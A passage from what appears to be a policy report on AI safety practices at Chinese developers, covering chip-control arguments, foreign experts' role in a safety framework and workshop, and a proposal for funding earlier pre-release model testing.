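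Several people at the laboratories told Graylin that American chip controls make AI less safe, because a company short of computing power is likely to test less thoroughly. This may be partly true, but the laboratories also want the chips, which gives them a reason to make the argument. A shortage of computing power cannot explain why a company has not published a safety framework, because that takes staff time and a decision by management.

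### What an outsider can affect

A private foundation may be able to influence foreign buyers, American developers and safety tests, but it cannot change China's regulatory priorities, its competition over open models or its supply of chips. Large customers could agree on a short list of test results they want to see before using any model, Chinese or American. Advocates who persuade an American company to keep a promise to pause would also give Chinese safety staff a better example to cite. A foundation could also fund research on safeguards that survive retraining, which all open-weight developers need and still lack.

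The best-documented foreign contribution to a Chinese company's safety work is the help foreign experts gave with the November companion framework, which a leading Chinese developer put its name to. Concordia AI and the American organisation FAR.AI held a workshop on open-weight models at WAIC in July 2026, and Tse and colleagues thank its participants for their input. They also thank Stephen Casper, a Western researcher on such models whose work they cite repeatedly.

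The workshop took place a few weeks before Z.ai announced its plans for GLM-5.3, so the advice could have influenced the release. But the acknowledgements do not name the participants, Z.ai cited the danger of misuse as its reason, and Mythos was an obvious precedent. DeepSeek turned to outside experts more directly by commissioning a test, although those experts were in Beijing. There is no public record yet of DeepSeek or any other leading Chinese developer changing a model because of an outside tester's findings.

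Outside groups could produce such a record more easily if they tested models earlier. A group that receives a model a month before release can report a weakness, then test again to see whether the developer fixed it. A foundation could offer to pay for the second test if the developer lets the testers publish the results of both.
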